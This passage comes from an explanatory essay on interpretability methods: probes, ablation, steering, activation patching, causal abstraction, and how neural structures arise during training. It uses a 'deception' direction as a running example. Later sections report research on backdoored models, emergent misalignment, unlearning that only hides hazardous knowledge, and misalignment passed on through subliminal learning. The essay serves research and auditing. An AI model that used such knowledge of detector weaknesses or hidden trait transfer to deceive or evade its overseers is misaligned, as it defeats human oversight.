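Even a very good description of a neuron doesn't show that neurons are the right units. Heap and colleagues found that autoencoders trained on random networks also produce entries that people can describe. Tigges and colleagues include random-direction baselines, which are the right kind of control. If arbitrary directions had as few modes as neurons do, the small number of modes would have to come from the text or the method, and the neurons' special role in the network's arithmetic wouldn't explain it.

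Comparisons of neurons with other units have had mixed results. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* found that in AlexNet, an early image network, principal components (the directions along which activations vary most) gave more complete and easily understood explanations than neurons did. For language models, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that neurons were as sparse a basis as sparse autoencoders, and that a circuit of about 100 neurons could control whether a verb agreed with its subject. *Towards Atoms of Large Language Models* requires a basic unit to describe the model's internal activity accurately and stay clear across different texts, and reports that neither neurons nor learned features fully do both.

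AlexNet is an old network, and Cammarata found that later changes in architecture had made vision models much easier to understand. After such changes, 99 to 100 per cent of the neurons in InceptionV1's last layer were easy to interpret, compared with almost none before. The AlexNet result may therefore be weak evidence about current language models, but it does show that the axes the arithmetic singles out needn't be the most informative ones. Cammarata's result is likewise evidence only about networks built like the improved one.

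### Fewer in proportion, more in number

All of Tigges and colleagues' sparsity figures came from one model. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, tested 23 open models with between 270 million and 35 billion parameters. For each model, the researchers measured how many neurons it had to keep on each token for its loss to rise by no more than 2.9 per cent. The share fell as models grew, from 37.9 per cent in the smallest Gemma 3 model to 21.5 per cent in the largest. But the largest has 36 times as many neurons, so the number it needed was about 20 times as high. The number also rose in the other three families of dense models, which have no separate experts:

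| Family | Parameters | Neurons needed per token |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 |

The model that Tigges and colleagues tested also looks less sparse if one counts the shared expert, which processes every token and which they left untouched. Their rule then keeps about 18 per cent of the active neurons, not 7.8 per cent. In two other mixture-of-experts models, much of the neurons' apparent selectivity came from the router. A neuron whose expert receives only punctuation will look like a punctuation neuron. When the researchers sorted the same tokens with k-means instead of the router, the neurons looked almost as selective. The researchers haven't yet run this check on the model that Tigges and colleagues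 used, where the choice of expert depends much less on what the token is.

This is a good objection to describing large models as sparse, but it doesn't refute Cammarata's main claim, because a model can use a great many neurons that each represent one thing. The number of neurons does affect how much one can learn by reading them individually. If a model needs 286,000 neurons to process one token, a reader would have 286,000 descriptions to work through, even if each one were clear. For a narrow question, such as whether a verb agrees with its subject, a hundred may be enough.

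### Who decides what counts as one job?

Cammarata acknowledges that the 90 per cent figure depends on judgement, because it changes with the threshold for ignoring weak activations and with what counts as "one thing". One neuron responds strongly to Donald Trump and more weakly to MAGA hats and people connected with him. A neuron for the *Titanic* responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. Someone could count each neuron as doing one job with offshoots or several related jobs. Taxonomists had the same trouble deciding whether feathers, wings and a short tail were one trait or three.

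Tools that count a neuron's functions also depend on a choice about how finely to divide them. *NeuronScope* (2026) sorts a neuron's activations into clusters by meaning and explains each cluster separately. It might split one neuron into "contextual causation" and "prepositional usage", but a coarser setting might merge the two. Tigges and colleagues group circuits instead of texts, which is probably an improvement because the circuits belong to the network. But someone still has to decide how different two circuits must be to count as two modes.

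Researchers can also miss what a direction's inputs have in common. For example, a direction that tracks entropy, the physicist's measure of disorder, would respond both to things getting warmer and to two gases mixing. A researcher who knows little physics might call it polysemantic. The cat-and-car neuron may have been a similar case. Researchers can just as easily see a single concept where there is none, because a determined researcher can find something in common between almost any two things. If they re-examine only the neurons that seem polysemantic, their corrections will mostly raise the share that seems to represent a single concept.

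Prediction offers some protection against this. "V shapes" is a better description than "cats and cars" because it correctly covers flames and fireboats, and because round things move the neuron's activation in the opposite direction. But a description can be checked only on the texts or pictures that somebody tries. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) would like to see Goodfire's methods tested on gibberish, on attempts to trick a model into misbehaving, and on patterns that a model can learn only from the prompt. Safety researchers most need the descriptions to hold in these cases, but a neuron might play a different role there than it does in ordinary text.

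Even a neuron with exactly one job may not stand for a concept. A computer stores whole numbers as bits, and the third bit from the right is 1 for 4 to 7, 12 to 15, and so on. That bit is one of the machine's own units. It follows an exact rule, and flipping it changes the result of a calculation. But a payroll program that uses it has no concept of "numbers that leave a remainder of at least 4 when divided by 8". The bit helps represent a salary only in combination with the other bits.

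Some neurons may be like this bit, and some concepts like the salary. Shone and Dunlap found that many neurons usually have to be changed to make a model get a fact wrong, although those neurons generally represent things related to that fact. If a model's concept of deception is the joint activity of several hundred neurons, each with a clear role, a complete and accurate list of those roles might not include deception.

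## Whether the network uses the cluster

A neuron can have an exact description and still have no effect on what the network does. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) gives a small example, a network that takes one number, x, and computes three hidden values: h₁ = x, h₂ = 0 and h₃ = x. The output is 0 × h₁ + 2 × h₂ + 1 × h₃, which always equals x. Although h₁ always matches the input, changing it wouldn't affect the output, because it is multiplied by 0.

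A probe on h₁ recovers the input perfectly, but h₁ has an output weight of zero, so setting it to 100 would not change the output. A probe on h₃ does as well, and h₃ is the value that carries the input to the output. To find out which value the network uses, a researcher has to change each one and see whether the output changes.

### Harding's conditions for representation

The philosopher Jacqueline Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, sets three conditions for saying that a network's activations represent some property of its input. Harding drew them from philosophical work on representation and proposed a test for each:

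| Condition | Test |
|---|---|
| Information: the activations carry information about the property | Train a probe and check it on new examples |
| Use: the network uses that information for its task | Reduce the information and see whether the output gets worse in the expected way |
| Misrepresentation: the activations can be wrong about the property | Correct them on an input where the network fails, and see whether the output improves |

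In the tiny network, h₁ meets the condition of information but not the condition of use. Some theories of representation do not require use. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) considers the view that states represent things by carrying information about them, as smoke carries information about fire. On that view, a successful probe is already good evidence of representation. But the simplest form of the view would count h₁ as a representation, even though nothing the network does depends on it.

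It is hard to test whether a network uses a cluster because nobody knows how the later layers read the activations. Harding suggests treating every plausible, successful probe for a property as a guess about how those layers read it. An intervention then counts as removing the information only if it makes the outputs of all these probes less certain and leaves the outputs of probes for other properties roughly unchanged. Without the second condition, an intervention meant to remove information about whether a noun is plural might also scramble information about which noun goes with which verb.

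How the output gets worse matters too. After "the man with the children", a model might give "is" a probability of 99 per cent and "are" 1 per cent. If removing the information about grammatical number changes this to 50 and 50, the model was probably using that information. If the model instead gives "was" 99 per cent and "were" 1 per cent, it is still matching the verb to a singular subject, and the intervention has damaged something else.

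Harding illustrates the misrepresentation condition with a hypothetical case in which BERT wrongly classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical. A researcher attributes the error to BERT representing "waltzes" as a verb, and can test this by changing the activations until the probes classify the word as a noun. If the explanation is right, BERT should then rate the sentence as more acceptable. *Representation in large language models* (2025) omits this condition, and *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) considers it redundant for beliefs, so whether it belongs on the list depends partly on one's theory of meaning.

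*Representation in large language models* also objects that Harding's conditions apply only relative to a task, which makes claims about representation less general. This limitation matters because a state that meets the conditions when a model argues about exam questions may fail them when it negotiates, so anyone who wants to credit the model with a concept of deception will have to test many tasks. But an experiment usually supports only the narrower claim about the task it tested.

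### Removing, adding and swapping

Ablation removes part of a network's activations. In the lie detector described earlier, the direction was (0.6, 0.8), and the activation (2, 1) had a reading of 2.0 along it. Subtracting 2.0 × (0.6, 0.8) leaves (0.8, −0.6), which has a reading of 0. The later layers then run on the altered activation, and the researcher compares the new output with the original.

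Setting the reading to zero may be a bad choice, however. In that example, honest sentences had an average reading of −0.2 and deceptive ones 4.8, so a reading of 0 makes every sentence look honest. Mean ablation instead sets the reading to its average over many inputs. With equal numbers of honest and deceptive sentences, that average is 2.3, and (2, 1) becomes (2.18, 1.24). Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2025), in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, prefer mean ablation because it preserves what all the prompts share, such as grammar, and keeps the activations closer to normal.

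Ablation can also miss a state that the network uses. In some models, normally inactive components take over when a researcher ablates another component, so the output hardly changes. The same information may be available along other directions, as Boxo and colleagues found. Elazar and colleagues therefore removed one direction after another from BERT until no linear probe succeeded. Harding points out that a nonlinear probe can still succeed afterward, and that the repeated removals may remove information about other properties.

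Steering pushes the activations along a direction instead of removing it. If the model then misleads its listener more often, the direction can control that behaviour, but this doesn't show that the network normally uses the direction to control it.

In an interchange intervention, also called activation patching, the researcher copies an internal state from one run of the network into another:

1. Run the network on a source input, such as "The Eiffel Tower is in", and store the activation of some part of it.
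2. Run the network on a base input, such as "The Colosseum is in", but replace that part's activation with the stored one.
3. Let the later layers finish, and compare the answer with the original.

If the answer changes from "Rome" to "Paris", the part probably helps the network recall where landmarks are. Researchers can also swap the reading along a single direction v of length 1:

new activation = base activation + (source reading − base reading) × v

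Swapping the deceptive average's reading of 4.8 into (2, 1) gives (2, 1) + 2.8 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3.68, 3.24).

A swap is easiest to interpret when the two inputs differ in only one property. Researchers can arrange that with names or pronouns, but hardly with honest and deceptive arguments, which differ in many ways at once. Harding adds that interpreting a swap requires assuming that the source activation correctly represents its own input, which is one of the things a researcher may want to find out.

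### Comparing the network with a causal model

A swap is more informative if the researcher predicts the result first. The prediction comes from a causal model, here a small algorithm with a named variable for each step. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) develops the theory for comparing such a model with a network. Researchers have applied the theory to weather patterns and human brains, where they also want to describe many small variables with a few large ones.

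Let N be the network, A the algorithm and Z one of the algorithm's variables, and let h be the part of the network that is supposed to hold Z. For a base input b and a source input s, the algorithm should correctly predict the result of the swap:

N(b, with h set to h(s)) = A(b, with Z set to Z(s))

For swaps of this kind, the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network if the equation holds for every pair of inputs and also when the researcher swaps several variables at once. In practice, researchers report the share of tested pairs for which the equation holds, called interchange intervention accuracy.

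Suppose a network adds three numbers, and a researcher thinks it computes T = x + y and then T + z. The base input is (1, 2, 3), which sums to 6, and the source input is (4, 5, 7), where T is 9. If the researcher is right, copying T from the source into the base should give 9 + 3 = 12.

If the network's hidden units hold x + y and z, copying the first unit gives 9 + 3 = 12, as predicted. Another network might have units for x and y + z. It gives the same sums on every input, so testing ordinary behaviour couldn't distinguish the two networks. But copying its first unit gives 4 + 5 = 9, and copying its second gives 1 + 12 = 13.

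The result depends on the choice of inputs. If the source is (4, 2, 7), T is 6 and the prediction is 6 + 3 = 9. Copying the first unit of the network with units for x and y + z also gives 4 + 5 = 9, but only because both inputs have 2 as their second number.

More than one algorithm can get a perfect score on the same network. A third network could store x, y and z in separate units and add them all in one step. Copying x and y together gives 4 + 5 + 3 = 12, which fits the algorithm that starts with x + y. Copying y and z together gives 1 + 5 + 7 = 13, which fits a rival algorithm that starts with y + z. Both algorithms fit on every pair of inputs, although this network never computes x + y or y + z.

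A real network may spread a variable over many neurons. Distributed alignment search therefore learns a rotation of the activation space, swaps some of the rotated coordinates with those from another input, and then rotates back. Training adjusts the rotation so that the network's output after a swap matches the algorithm's as often as possible. This can find variables that no single neuron holds, but it also means the rotation is chosen to make the test succeed.

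### Swaps that wake a dormant pathway

Makelov and colleagues showed in 2023 how such a search can go wrong. Their tiny network outputs 2h₂ + h₃, so h₁ never affects the output, and h₂ is 0 for every input. Combining h₁ and h₂ equally gives the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2. An input of 1 produces the hidden values (1, 0, 1), and an input of 5 produces (5, 0, 5). Replacing the first input's value along this direction with the second's adds (2, 2, 0) to the first input's hidden values, which become (3, 2, 1). The output is then 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, the same as for an input of 5, as if the direction had carried the input to the output.

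The two inputs produced different values of h₁, and the swap transferred some of that difference to h₂. The output depends on h₂, but h₂ never varies when the network runs normally, so the swap created a new route to the output rather than finding the one the network uses.

The same thing happened in GPT-2 Small. Given "Then, Mary and John went to the store. John gave a book to", the model answers "Mary". Earlier work had found that some attention heads, which move information between tokens, signal whether the repeated name came first or second. Later heads use the signal to copy the other name. One MLP layer sits between the two groups and seemed to contribute little. Makelov and colleagues trained a direction in that layer's activations so that swapping along it would make the model prefer the wrong name:

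| What they swapped | Average fall in preference for the right name |
|---|---|
| The trained direction in the MLP layer | 46.7% |
| The same direction, without the part that later layers can't read | 13.5% |
| The whole MLP layer | −8% |
| A direction in the residual stream | 140.7% |
| The same direction, without a part found in the same way | 127.5% |

A fall of more than 100 per cent means the model on average gave the wrong name a higher score than the right one. Swapping the whole MLP layer also swaps everything along the trained direction, yet it slightly increased the right name's lead. If the direction had carried the signal, removing a part of it that can't affect the later layers should have made no difference, but it did. The direction in the residual stream passed this check.

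The result could also mean that the MLP layer contains two states that both carry the signal and normally cancel each other out, and that the swap changed only one of them. In the tiny network this description is just as good, because rotating the hidden values exchanges the roles of the misleading direction and h₃. Makelov and colleagues think it implausible for real models, since almost every MLP layer between two communicating parts would have to contain such a pair. On either description, the layer as a whole contributed little to the answer, so the swap along one direction was misleading about the layer's role.

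### When the map does the work

Distributed alignment search uses rotations, which assumes that each variable lies along straight directions. If models store some concepts in curved arrangements, it seems natural to allow curved maps too. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that with no limit on the map, the test becomes trivial. Some map will match any algorithm perfectly to any network, provided that:

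- the possible inputs are countable, as strings of text are;
- every layer keeps enough information to tell all inputs apart;
- in every layer, some activation would produce each possible output;
- the network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, for the algorithm's steps;
- the network gives the right answers on the task.

Roughly, the proof works because different inputs produce different activations. An unrestricted map can treat each combination of base and source inputs as a separate case and send it to an activation that produces the algorithm's answer. The map is then a lookup table for the algorithm, and the network only has to turn the chosen activation into an output.

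Sutter and colleagues also trained such maps for the task of naming the right person, using an algorithm that first determines the order of the names. The two smallest Pythia models they tested had failed to learn this task, but nonlinear maps still matched the algorithm to them. Nonlinear maps also matched it perfectly to untrained models of every size, whose weights were random. A Pythia model with 410 million parameters began to succeed at the task after about 3,000 training steps, but the most flexible map matched the algorithm to it almost perfectly from the start. With a linear map, the match improved roughly as the model's performance did.

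So linear maps appear to track something real. Sutter and colleagues lean towards that view but say they can't justify it formally, and their linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model did on the task itself. The maps they trained also had limits that the theorem leaves out. In a simpler task, one algorithm stayed at about 50 per cent with every kind of map, probably because even the nonlinear ones weren't flexible enough. The nonlinear maps for the naming task scored poorly on names that weren't in the training data. This suggests that testing maps on new names is useful, because a variable that the network really uses should work for those names too, whereas a lookup table has no entries for them.

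Hewitt and Liang found that probes can learn random labels. Intervening on the network has a similar problem. If the analyst can choose any map between activations and concepts, the result still partly reflects that choice.

### Features that look separate but interfere

Even a modest linear intervention may change more than the concept it is named for. In *From Isolation to Entanglement*, Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested this with sentences generated from a grammar, so they knew each sentence's voice, tense, sentiment and subject area. They trained sparse autoencoders on the activations of Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B. Judged by correlation, most of the autoencoders' dictionary entries appeared to track only one concept, although each concept was spread over several entries.

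Mueller and colleagues then steered the models with one entry at a time and used probes on the last layer to measure the effects. Steering usually strengthened the intended concept, but it also changed many unrelated ones. They divided the effect on the intended concept by the total effect on the others. In eleven of their twelve main comparisons, this score averaged between 0.25 and 0.33, so the side effects together were three to four times the intended effect. A few entries scored much higher, above 1.

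Steering with two entries at once had almost exactly the sum of their separate effects, so the entries didn't interfere with each other. But each still had its own side effects. Showing that two directions don't overlap is therefore not enough, because later layers may still connect both to the same outputs.

It is less clear how far this applies to ordinary steering. Mueller and colleagues set each entry to five times its highest normal value, and some of the side effects may come from using such large values. They measured the effects with probes rather than in the text the models wrote. They also chose the entries with the largest estimated effect on a concept, which may not be the ones that tracked it best. Still, the correlations showed no sign of the interference, so someone who relied on them would have expected far fewer side effects.

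### Controls

These failures suggest that a researcher should compare a "deception" direction with controls before concluding that the network uses it. One control is to push the activations equally far in random directions. If many of those pushes change the model's honesty as much, the chosen direction has no special role. Elazar and colleagues made a similar comparison in BERT by removing random subspaces with as many dimensions as the one they were testing. A stricter control would be to push along a direction for some other real difference between texts, such as politeness.

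The size of the push should also be normal for the network. In the running example, adding 3 times the direction to (2, 1) gives a reading of 5.0, which a deceptive sentence might well produce. Adding 30 times the direction gives 32.0, and a strange answer at that level is weak evidence of how the network usually works. Even a push of normal size can create values that never occur on real inputs. In Makelov and colleagues' tiny network, the swap set h₂ to only 2, but h₂ is 0 on every real input. The researcher should therefore check whether the network ever produces such a combination of values, and remove any part of the direction that has no effect on later layers.

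Effects on unrelated tasks also matter. If steering against "deception" makes the model worse at arithmetic, the direction affects more than deception. The model may also tell fewer lies only because it can no longer write coherent sentences. Harding's probes for other properties can reveal some of this damage even when the output looks fine.

If the researcher has learned a map as well as a direction, it should work on new wording and fail on an untrained network.

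### Which evidence supports which claim

Joshi and colleagues sort claims about a network into associations, effects of interventions, and counterfactuals, using a scheme from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. As in the earlier example of refusal, probes support only claims about associations, while steering or swaps support claims about the effects of interventions. A counterfactual claim is about what would have happened in a particular case, such as that a certain change to the activations would have made the model refuse a prompt that had tricked it into complying.

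A researcher can run the same prompt through a network again with one state changed, which can't be done with a patient. If the model now refuses, the change caused the refusal on that prompt, but this doesn't show what would happen with other prompts. The researcher also has to specify what should stay fixed, since other components may respond to the change.

Joshi and colleagues warn that evidence of sufficiency does not establish necessity. A swap that changes the answer shows that the altered state is enough to shift the output, but the network might have reached its usual answer by another route. Makelov and colleagues (2025) measure sufficiency and necessity separately. In their version of the naming task, GPT-2's log-odds for the right name averaged about 3.3, which corresponds to the right name being about 27 times as likely as the wrong one. To measure sufficiency, they kept only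 the part of the activations explained by their named features and calculated how much of the 3.3 remained.

To measure necessity, they removed the features' part of the activation, leaving the average activation plus whatever the features didn't explain. They compared the result with full mean ablation. Suppose full mean ablation reduces 3.3 to 0.3, and removing only the features' part reduces it to 0.6. The necessity score is then 1 − (0.6 − 0.3)/(3.3 − 0.3) = 0.9, so removing the features does nearly as much damage as removing everything specific to the prompt.

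Steering results are also easy to overstate. If a vector reliably makes a model more polite, Joshi and colleagues would say that it gives the researcher a way to control the model's politeness. Before saying that the model has a variable for politeness, they would also want the vector to work on other kinds of text, leave other concepts unchanged, and ideally fit into a causal model of how the network produces its answers.

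Joshi and colleagues examined 186 claims in 50 interpretability papers and found that about half could be read as stronger than the evidence allowed. For example, papers described the results of swaps with phrases such as "the circuit", which suggests that there is only one. They blame the field's unsettled vocabulary more than its experiments. This explanation is charitable, but a reader who takes such a phrase literally will still believe more than the experiment showed.

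### Use and meaning

Even if later layers depend on a direction, and its effect is specific and occurs at normal strengths, the researcher still has to decide what to call it. Suppose the adding network with units for x + y and z only received inputs whose first two numbers were equal. Copying the first unit from (4, 4, 7) into (1, 1, 3) gives 8 + 3 = 11. Algorithms with a variable for "x plus y" or "twice x" both predict 11, so the result can't show which name is right.

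Inputs such as (4, 5, 7) would distinguish these two. It is harder to find texts that separate "deceptive" from "under instructions to be dishonest" and from everything else that tends to accompany deception. If no intervention can change one property without changing the other, Harding allows that there may be no fact about which one the activations represent.

Williams and colleagues ask more generally what makes a state represent cats and not dogs or cat-shaped things. It might be the inputs that produce the state or the behaviour it leads to. If the inputs matter, two states with the same effects on a network's later layers could still mean different things.

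## How the cluster arose: training history and convergence between models

Researchers usually steer a network, or swap its activations, after its training has finished. In *Interpretability Creationism* (The Gradient, 2023), Naomi Saphra, who studies how language models change during training, argues that researchers also need to know how the network's structures arose. Saphra gives the example of the cuckoo. For centuries, Europeans believed that a cuckoo's egg was an honour to the bird whose nest it lay in, and that the bird raised the chick out of Christian hospitality. They could see the bird feeding the chick, but they misread why because they didn't know how cuckoos had evolved to exploit other birds.

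### Working parts, leftovers and side effects

A structure in a finished network may be a working part, but Saphra offers several other explanations. It may have been useful earlier in training and now be a leftover, like the human tailbone. It may have been a step towards something else, as sensitivity to light had to come before complex eyes. Or it may be a side effect that never did anything, like much of our DNA.

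Language models change how they predict text during training. Early on they behave like n-gram models, which predict the next word from the last few words, and later they pick up longer grammatical patterns. A unit that served the early strategy could remain as a leftover after the network has stopped relying on it.

Saphra gave another example in a 2025 interview, Quanta Magazine's *To Understand AI, Watch How It Evolves*. Some neurons in image classifiers respond strongly to only one class of picture, such as cats. When researchers prevented a network from developing such neurons, its performance improved. This is good evidence that a classifier doesn't need them, but a network that has developed them may still depend on them.

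Saphra gives two reasons why a structure may be a leftover even if ablating it changes the network's behavior. First, an intervention can put the network into a state that never occurred in training, and the network may then behave erratically whether or not the altered part mattered. Second, silencing a neuron may ruin a model's French only because the neuron interacts strongly with many other parts. Keeping the changes to a normal size and testing unrelated tasks should reduce both problems, though probably not remove them.

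Saphra proposes repeating the analysis at several checkpoints, which are the network's weights saved at different points in training. For a "deception" cluster, a researcher could measure at each checkpoint how well a probe detects the distinction, how much steering changes the model's honesty, and how often the model misleads someone when it has a reason to. If the cluster formed long before the model could mislead anyone, it probably arose for some other purpose, such as following stories about liars.

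If a structure is responsible for an ability, the two should arise at about the same time. Saphra and colleagues saw this in masked language models, which learn by filling in blanks. Immediately after one type of internal structure developed, the models began to improve quickly on some difficult points of grammar. Timing alone is weak evidence, because many things improve during training. Saphra therefore also compares training runs that differ only in their random start. If the runs with more of the structure also have more of the ability, the two are more likely to be connected.

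A model's training history can also help to explain why activations are similar. In some language models, words that are closely linked in a sentence's grammar have similar activations. The model may be representing grammar, or it may only be registering which words often occur together. "Football" and "match" are grammatically linked in the phrase "football match", but they also often occur together. Saphra thinks the order of learning supports the grammatical explanation, at least for some models. These models learn short-range links first, and they learn longer ones more easily when they can build them from short, familiar phrases.

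In one of Saphra's projects, text classifiers trained from different random seeds fell into distinct clusters that generalised differently. Checkpoints showed that models near the centre of either cluster settled further into it as training went on, but some others moved to the better cluster. This suggests that the worse cluster was a stable endpoint for some runs, while others were slow to reach the better one.

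Saphra accepts that observation can't replace intervention. Biologists who study antibiotic resistance have to expose bacteria to antibiotics, and causal claims about networks need experiments too. A practical obstacle is that companies rarely let outsiders see intermediate checkpoints of their models, let alone more than one training run.

### What descent can mean in a network

A researcher can follow one unit through training, because the 500th neuron in layer 10 after a thousand steps is still the 500th neuron in layer 10 after a million, even if it now responds to something different. A researcher can also compare a base model, trained on a very large body of text, with models fine-tuned from it, which start with a copy of its weights and are trained further on a smaller dataset.

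The second kind of descent is closer to biological descent. Biologists have to infer which bone in a bat's wing corresponds to which bone in an arm, but each neuron in a fine-tuned model obviously corresponds to the one in the same position in the base model. Like homologous bones, the two neurons may now do different jobs.

The cladists' rule about shared novelties also applies to models. Suppose a company turns a base model into a chat model, then makes a coding assistant and a maths tutor out of the chat model. If all four have a neuron for cats, the three later models probably inherited it from the base. If the chat model, the assistant and the tutor have a direction for refusing requests but the base doesn't, the direction is a novelty of that branch. A researcher who finds a "deception" cluster in a model fine-tuned to lie should look for it in the base model too. If it is already there,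 the fine-tuning didn't create it, and the base model may have learned it from what people write about liars.

The comparison with species fails in other ways. A species is a population whose members reproduce and vary, and natural selection changes how common each variant is. A training run usually has one network that doesn't reproduce. Gradient descent, the procedure that trains it, makes small changes to all the weights at once to reduce the error. Training is perhaps more like an animal growing up than a species evolving. Lineages of models can also mix, as those of bacteria do, because developers train some models on text that other models wrote.

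*Measuring Neural Network Similarity* (2026), an opinion article, applies the word "homology" to networks with a common design, such as ResNet-50 and ResNet-101, two image networks that differ in their number of layers. It treats convolutional networks and transformers that classify images equally well as a case of convergence. It calls these parallels conceptual rather than literal, because networks have no phylogenetic inheritance. A common design is also a poor guide to common concepts. The article describes a tiny two-input network that, with the same design but different weights, can compute "both", "either" or "exactly one".

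### A neuron that grew

Cammarata's neuron for "iy" is an example of descent within one training run. It first responded to those letters, then to "diy", and then to "do it yourself". The three texts belong together because the neuron's response extended from each one to the next during training. "Iy" and "diy" share letters, and "diy" and "do it yourself" share a meaning, but neither spelling nor meaning alone would group all three.

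Cammarata calls this pattern recursive generalization and compares it to a branch sprouting smaller branches. He saw something similar when he retrained InceptionV1 and tracked the neurons that were hardest to interpret, which had expanded to respond to related features.

Explanations of how a trained neuron came to respond to different things are easy to invent, because a long enough chain of associations can connect almost any two things. Cats, for example, can be connected to horoscopes through lions and the constellation Leo. But an explanation of how the responses developed also predicts their order, which a researcher can test with checkpoints saved during training. If the neuron responded to "do it yourself" before it responded to "iy", then the explanation that it started with "iy" would be wrong.

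The growth explains why the neuron responds to such a mixed set, but it doesn't show whether the set is a concept. The neuron adds to the residual stream along the same line in all three cases, which is a reason to count it as one unit. Later layers may still respond differently to "iy" and "do it yourself", because other neurons distinguish them.

### What fine-tuned models inherit

Shone and Dunlap compared each neuron of several fine-tuned models with the same neuron in the base model. Researchers had deliberately given these models odd behaviours. Some had backdoors and misbehaved only when the prompt contained a trigger. Others showed emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow set of bad examples makes a model behave badly in unrelated situations. Shone and Dunlap report that fine-tuning reuses functions the neurons acquired in pretraining, and that comparing the neurons helps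 an auditor discover the hidden behaviour.

If fine-tuning mostly reuses existing parts of the network, the boundaries of a "new" category may come from the base model. This could help explain emergent misalignment. If the fine-tuning examples all contain insecure code, but the neurons they strengthen already responded to wrongdoing in general, then fine-tuning would affect much more than the code the model writes.

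Shone and Dunlap also examined models that developers had trained to forget hazardous cybersecurity knowledge. Most of the training methods seemed to hide the knowledge rather than remove it, and the methods that generalised seemed to work somewhat like a backdoor. A structure inherited from the base model can therefore remain intact even when the model's ordinary answers show no sign of it.

Narrowly fine-tuned models may not be typical. Narrow fine-tuning leaves unusually strong traces in a model's activations, and mixing ordinary text into the training data mostly removes them. The training that turns a base model into a general assistant is much broader, so it may change the base model's existing parts more.

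### Traits passed on through numbers

In 2025 Cloud and colleagues described a stranger kind of inheritance, which they called subliminal learning. It works like this:

1. Tell a teacher model that it loves cats, and ask it to continue sequences of random numbers.
2. Discard every reply that contains anything except numbers.
3. Fine-tune a student model on the remaining replies, without telling it anything about cats.
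4. Ask the student for its favourite animal.

The student names cats more often than before. Cloud and colleagues found the effect when teacher and student shared a base model, but not when their base models differed.

A toy model can show why the base matters. Suppose a network has two weights, both starting at 0. Its preference for cats equals the first weight, and its preference for the number 7 equals the sum of the two. Raising the first weight to 1 produces a teacher with a preference for cats and, as a side effect, for 7. A student copied from the same base is trained only to match the teacher's preference for 7. Gradient descent raises both of the student's weights equally, to 0.5 each, so its preference for cats rises to 0.5.

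In a student with a different base, the liking for 7 might be the second weight minus the first. If this student learns to like 7 equally well, its weights change to −0.5 and 0.5, so its liking for cats falls. The link between cats and 7 is an accident of the first base. When two models share an accident like this, that is good evidence that they have a common ancestor.

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that the effect is fragile in open models. LoRA is a cheap form of fine-tuning that leaves each original matrix of weights W₀ unchanged and learns a small correction to it:

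W = W₀ + (α/r)BA

Here α sets the size of the correction. B and A are thin matrices, and their shared dimension r, the rank, limits how complicated the correction can be. For a matrix of 4,000 by 4,000 weights, a correction of rank 8 needs 64,000 numbers instead of 16 million.

They tested a preference for wolves in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which named wolves in 8.9 per cent of its answers before subliminal training. Afterwards it named them in 20.8 per cent at rank 8, 50.4 per cent at rank 32 and only 10.3 per cent at rank 512. In their animal tests, the effect disappeared when they trained all the weights directly.

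The prompt mattered just as much. When the system prompt in training began "You are ChatGPT", the student named wolves in 97.9 per cent of its answers under that prompt, but in 0.9 per cent under Qwen's usual one. In other tests, applying the correction only at the word "Qwen" in the prompt produced most of the effect. So the student had learned to shift its output when a particular name appeared, rather than acquiring a general preference for an animal.

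Still, the effect does not seem to be only a LoRA artifact. In *Subliminal Steering* (2026), the researchers gave the teacher its trait by adding a vector to its activations instead of prompting it, and the student acquired the trait even when they trained all of the student's weights. In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, Askin (2026) studied misaligned teachers and found that the choice of data affected how much misalignment the student inherited, while the teacher determined the subjects and tasks in which that misalignment was strongest.

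*Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that a student model may also become more inclined to show traits related to the one its teacher had. Grouping traits by which ones change together in training is an attractive way to look for a model's own categories because it doesn't require choosing a measure of distance between activations. But people still choose which traits to test, and a change in a model's answers doesn't show which internal state produced it.

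### Which parts does training select?

Anyone who explains a cluster by its descent should specify what descends. Biologists disagree about whether natural selection acts on genes, organisms or groups, but they can at least count copies of each. Some researchers think of circuits as the units that survive or disappear in training. CarolusRenniusVitellius (2026), in *Slouching Towards Interpretability*, began with this view and came to doubt it, because its predictions vary greatly with what counts as a circuit and as its environment.

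Suppose one route through a network multiplies the input by a weight a and then by a weight b. Gradient descent changes each weight by an amount proportional to the other, so if b is 0, a doesn't change. The two weights therefore tend to grow or stagnate together, and it seems reasonable to call the pair a unit.

But weight a may also feed a third weight, c. Weights a and b might grow together on legal texts, while a and c grow together on recipes. These could be two circuits that share a part or one circuit with two uses, and the mathematics of training gives no reason to prefer either description. CarolusRenniusVitellius suggests working backwards by looking for parts that "live together, die together" and calling those the circuits. The answer still depends on which texts we examine and how closely we require the parts to move together. Craver similarly found that people have to decide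 where a mechanism ends.

### Do capable models converge?

Networks that start from separate random weights often develop similar parts. *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) traces research on this back to 2015. Researchers writing in the online journal Distill found neurons that detect curves in every vision model they explored in detail. Later, Anthropic's *decomposing language models into understandable components* reported that the features in its learned dictionaries were largely universal between models.

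In 2024 Huh and colleagues generalized such findings into the Platonic representation hypothesis, which holds that as models become more capable, they converge on a shared statistical representation of the world, even if they differ in design, data or type of input. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) explains the idea by treating pictures, text and brain activity as projections of one underlying reality. A photograph of a dog on a beach and a caption describing it both depend on the same scene, so networks that learn enough from either should represent it similarly.

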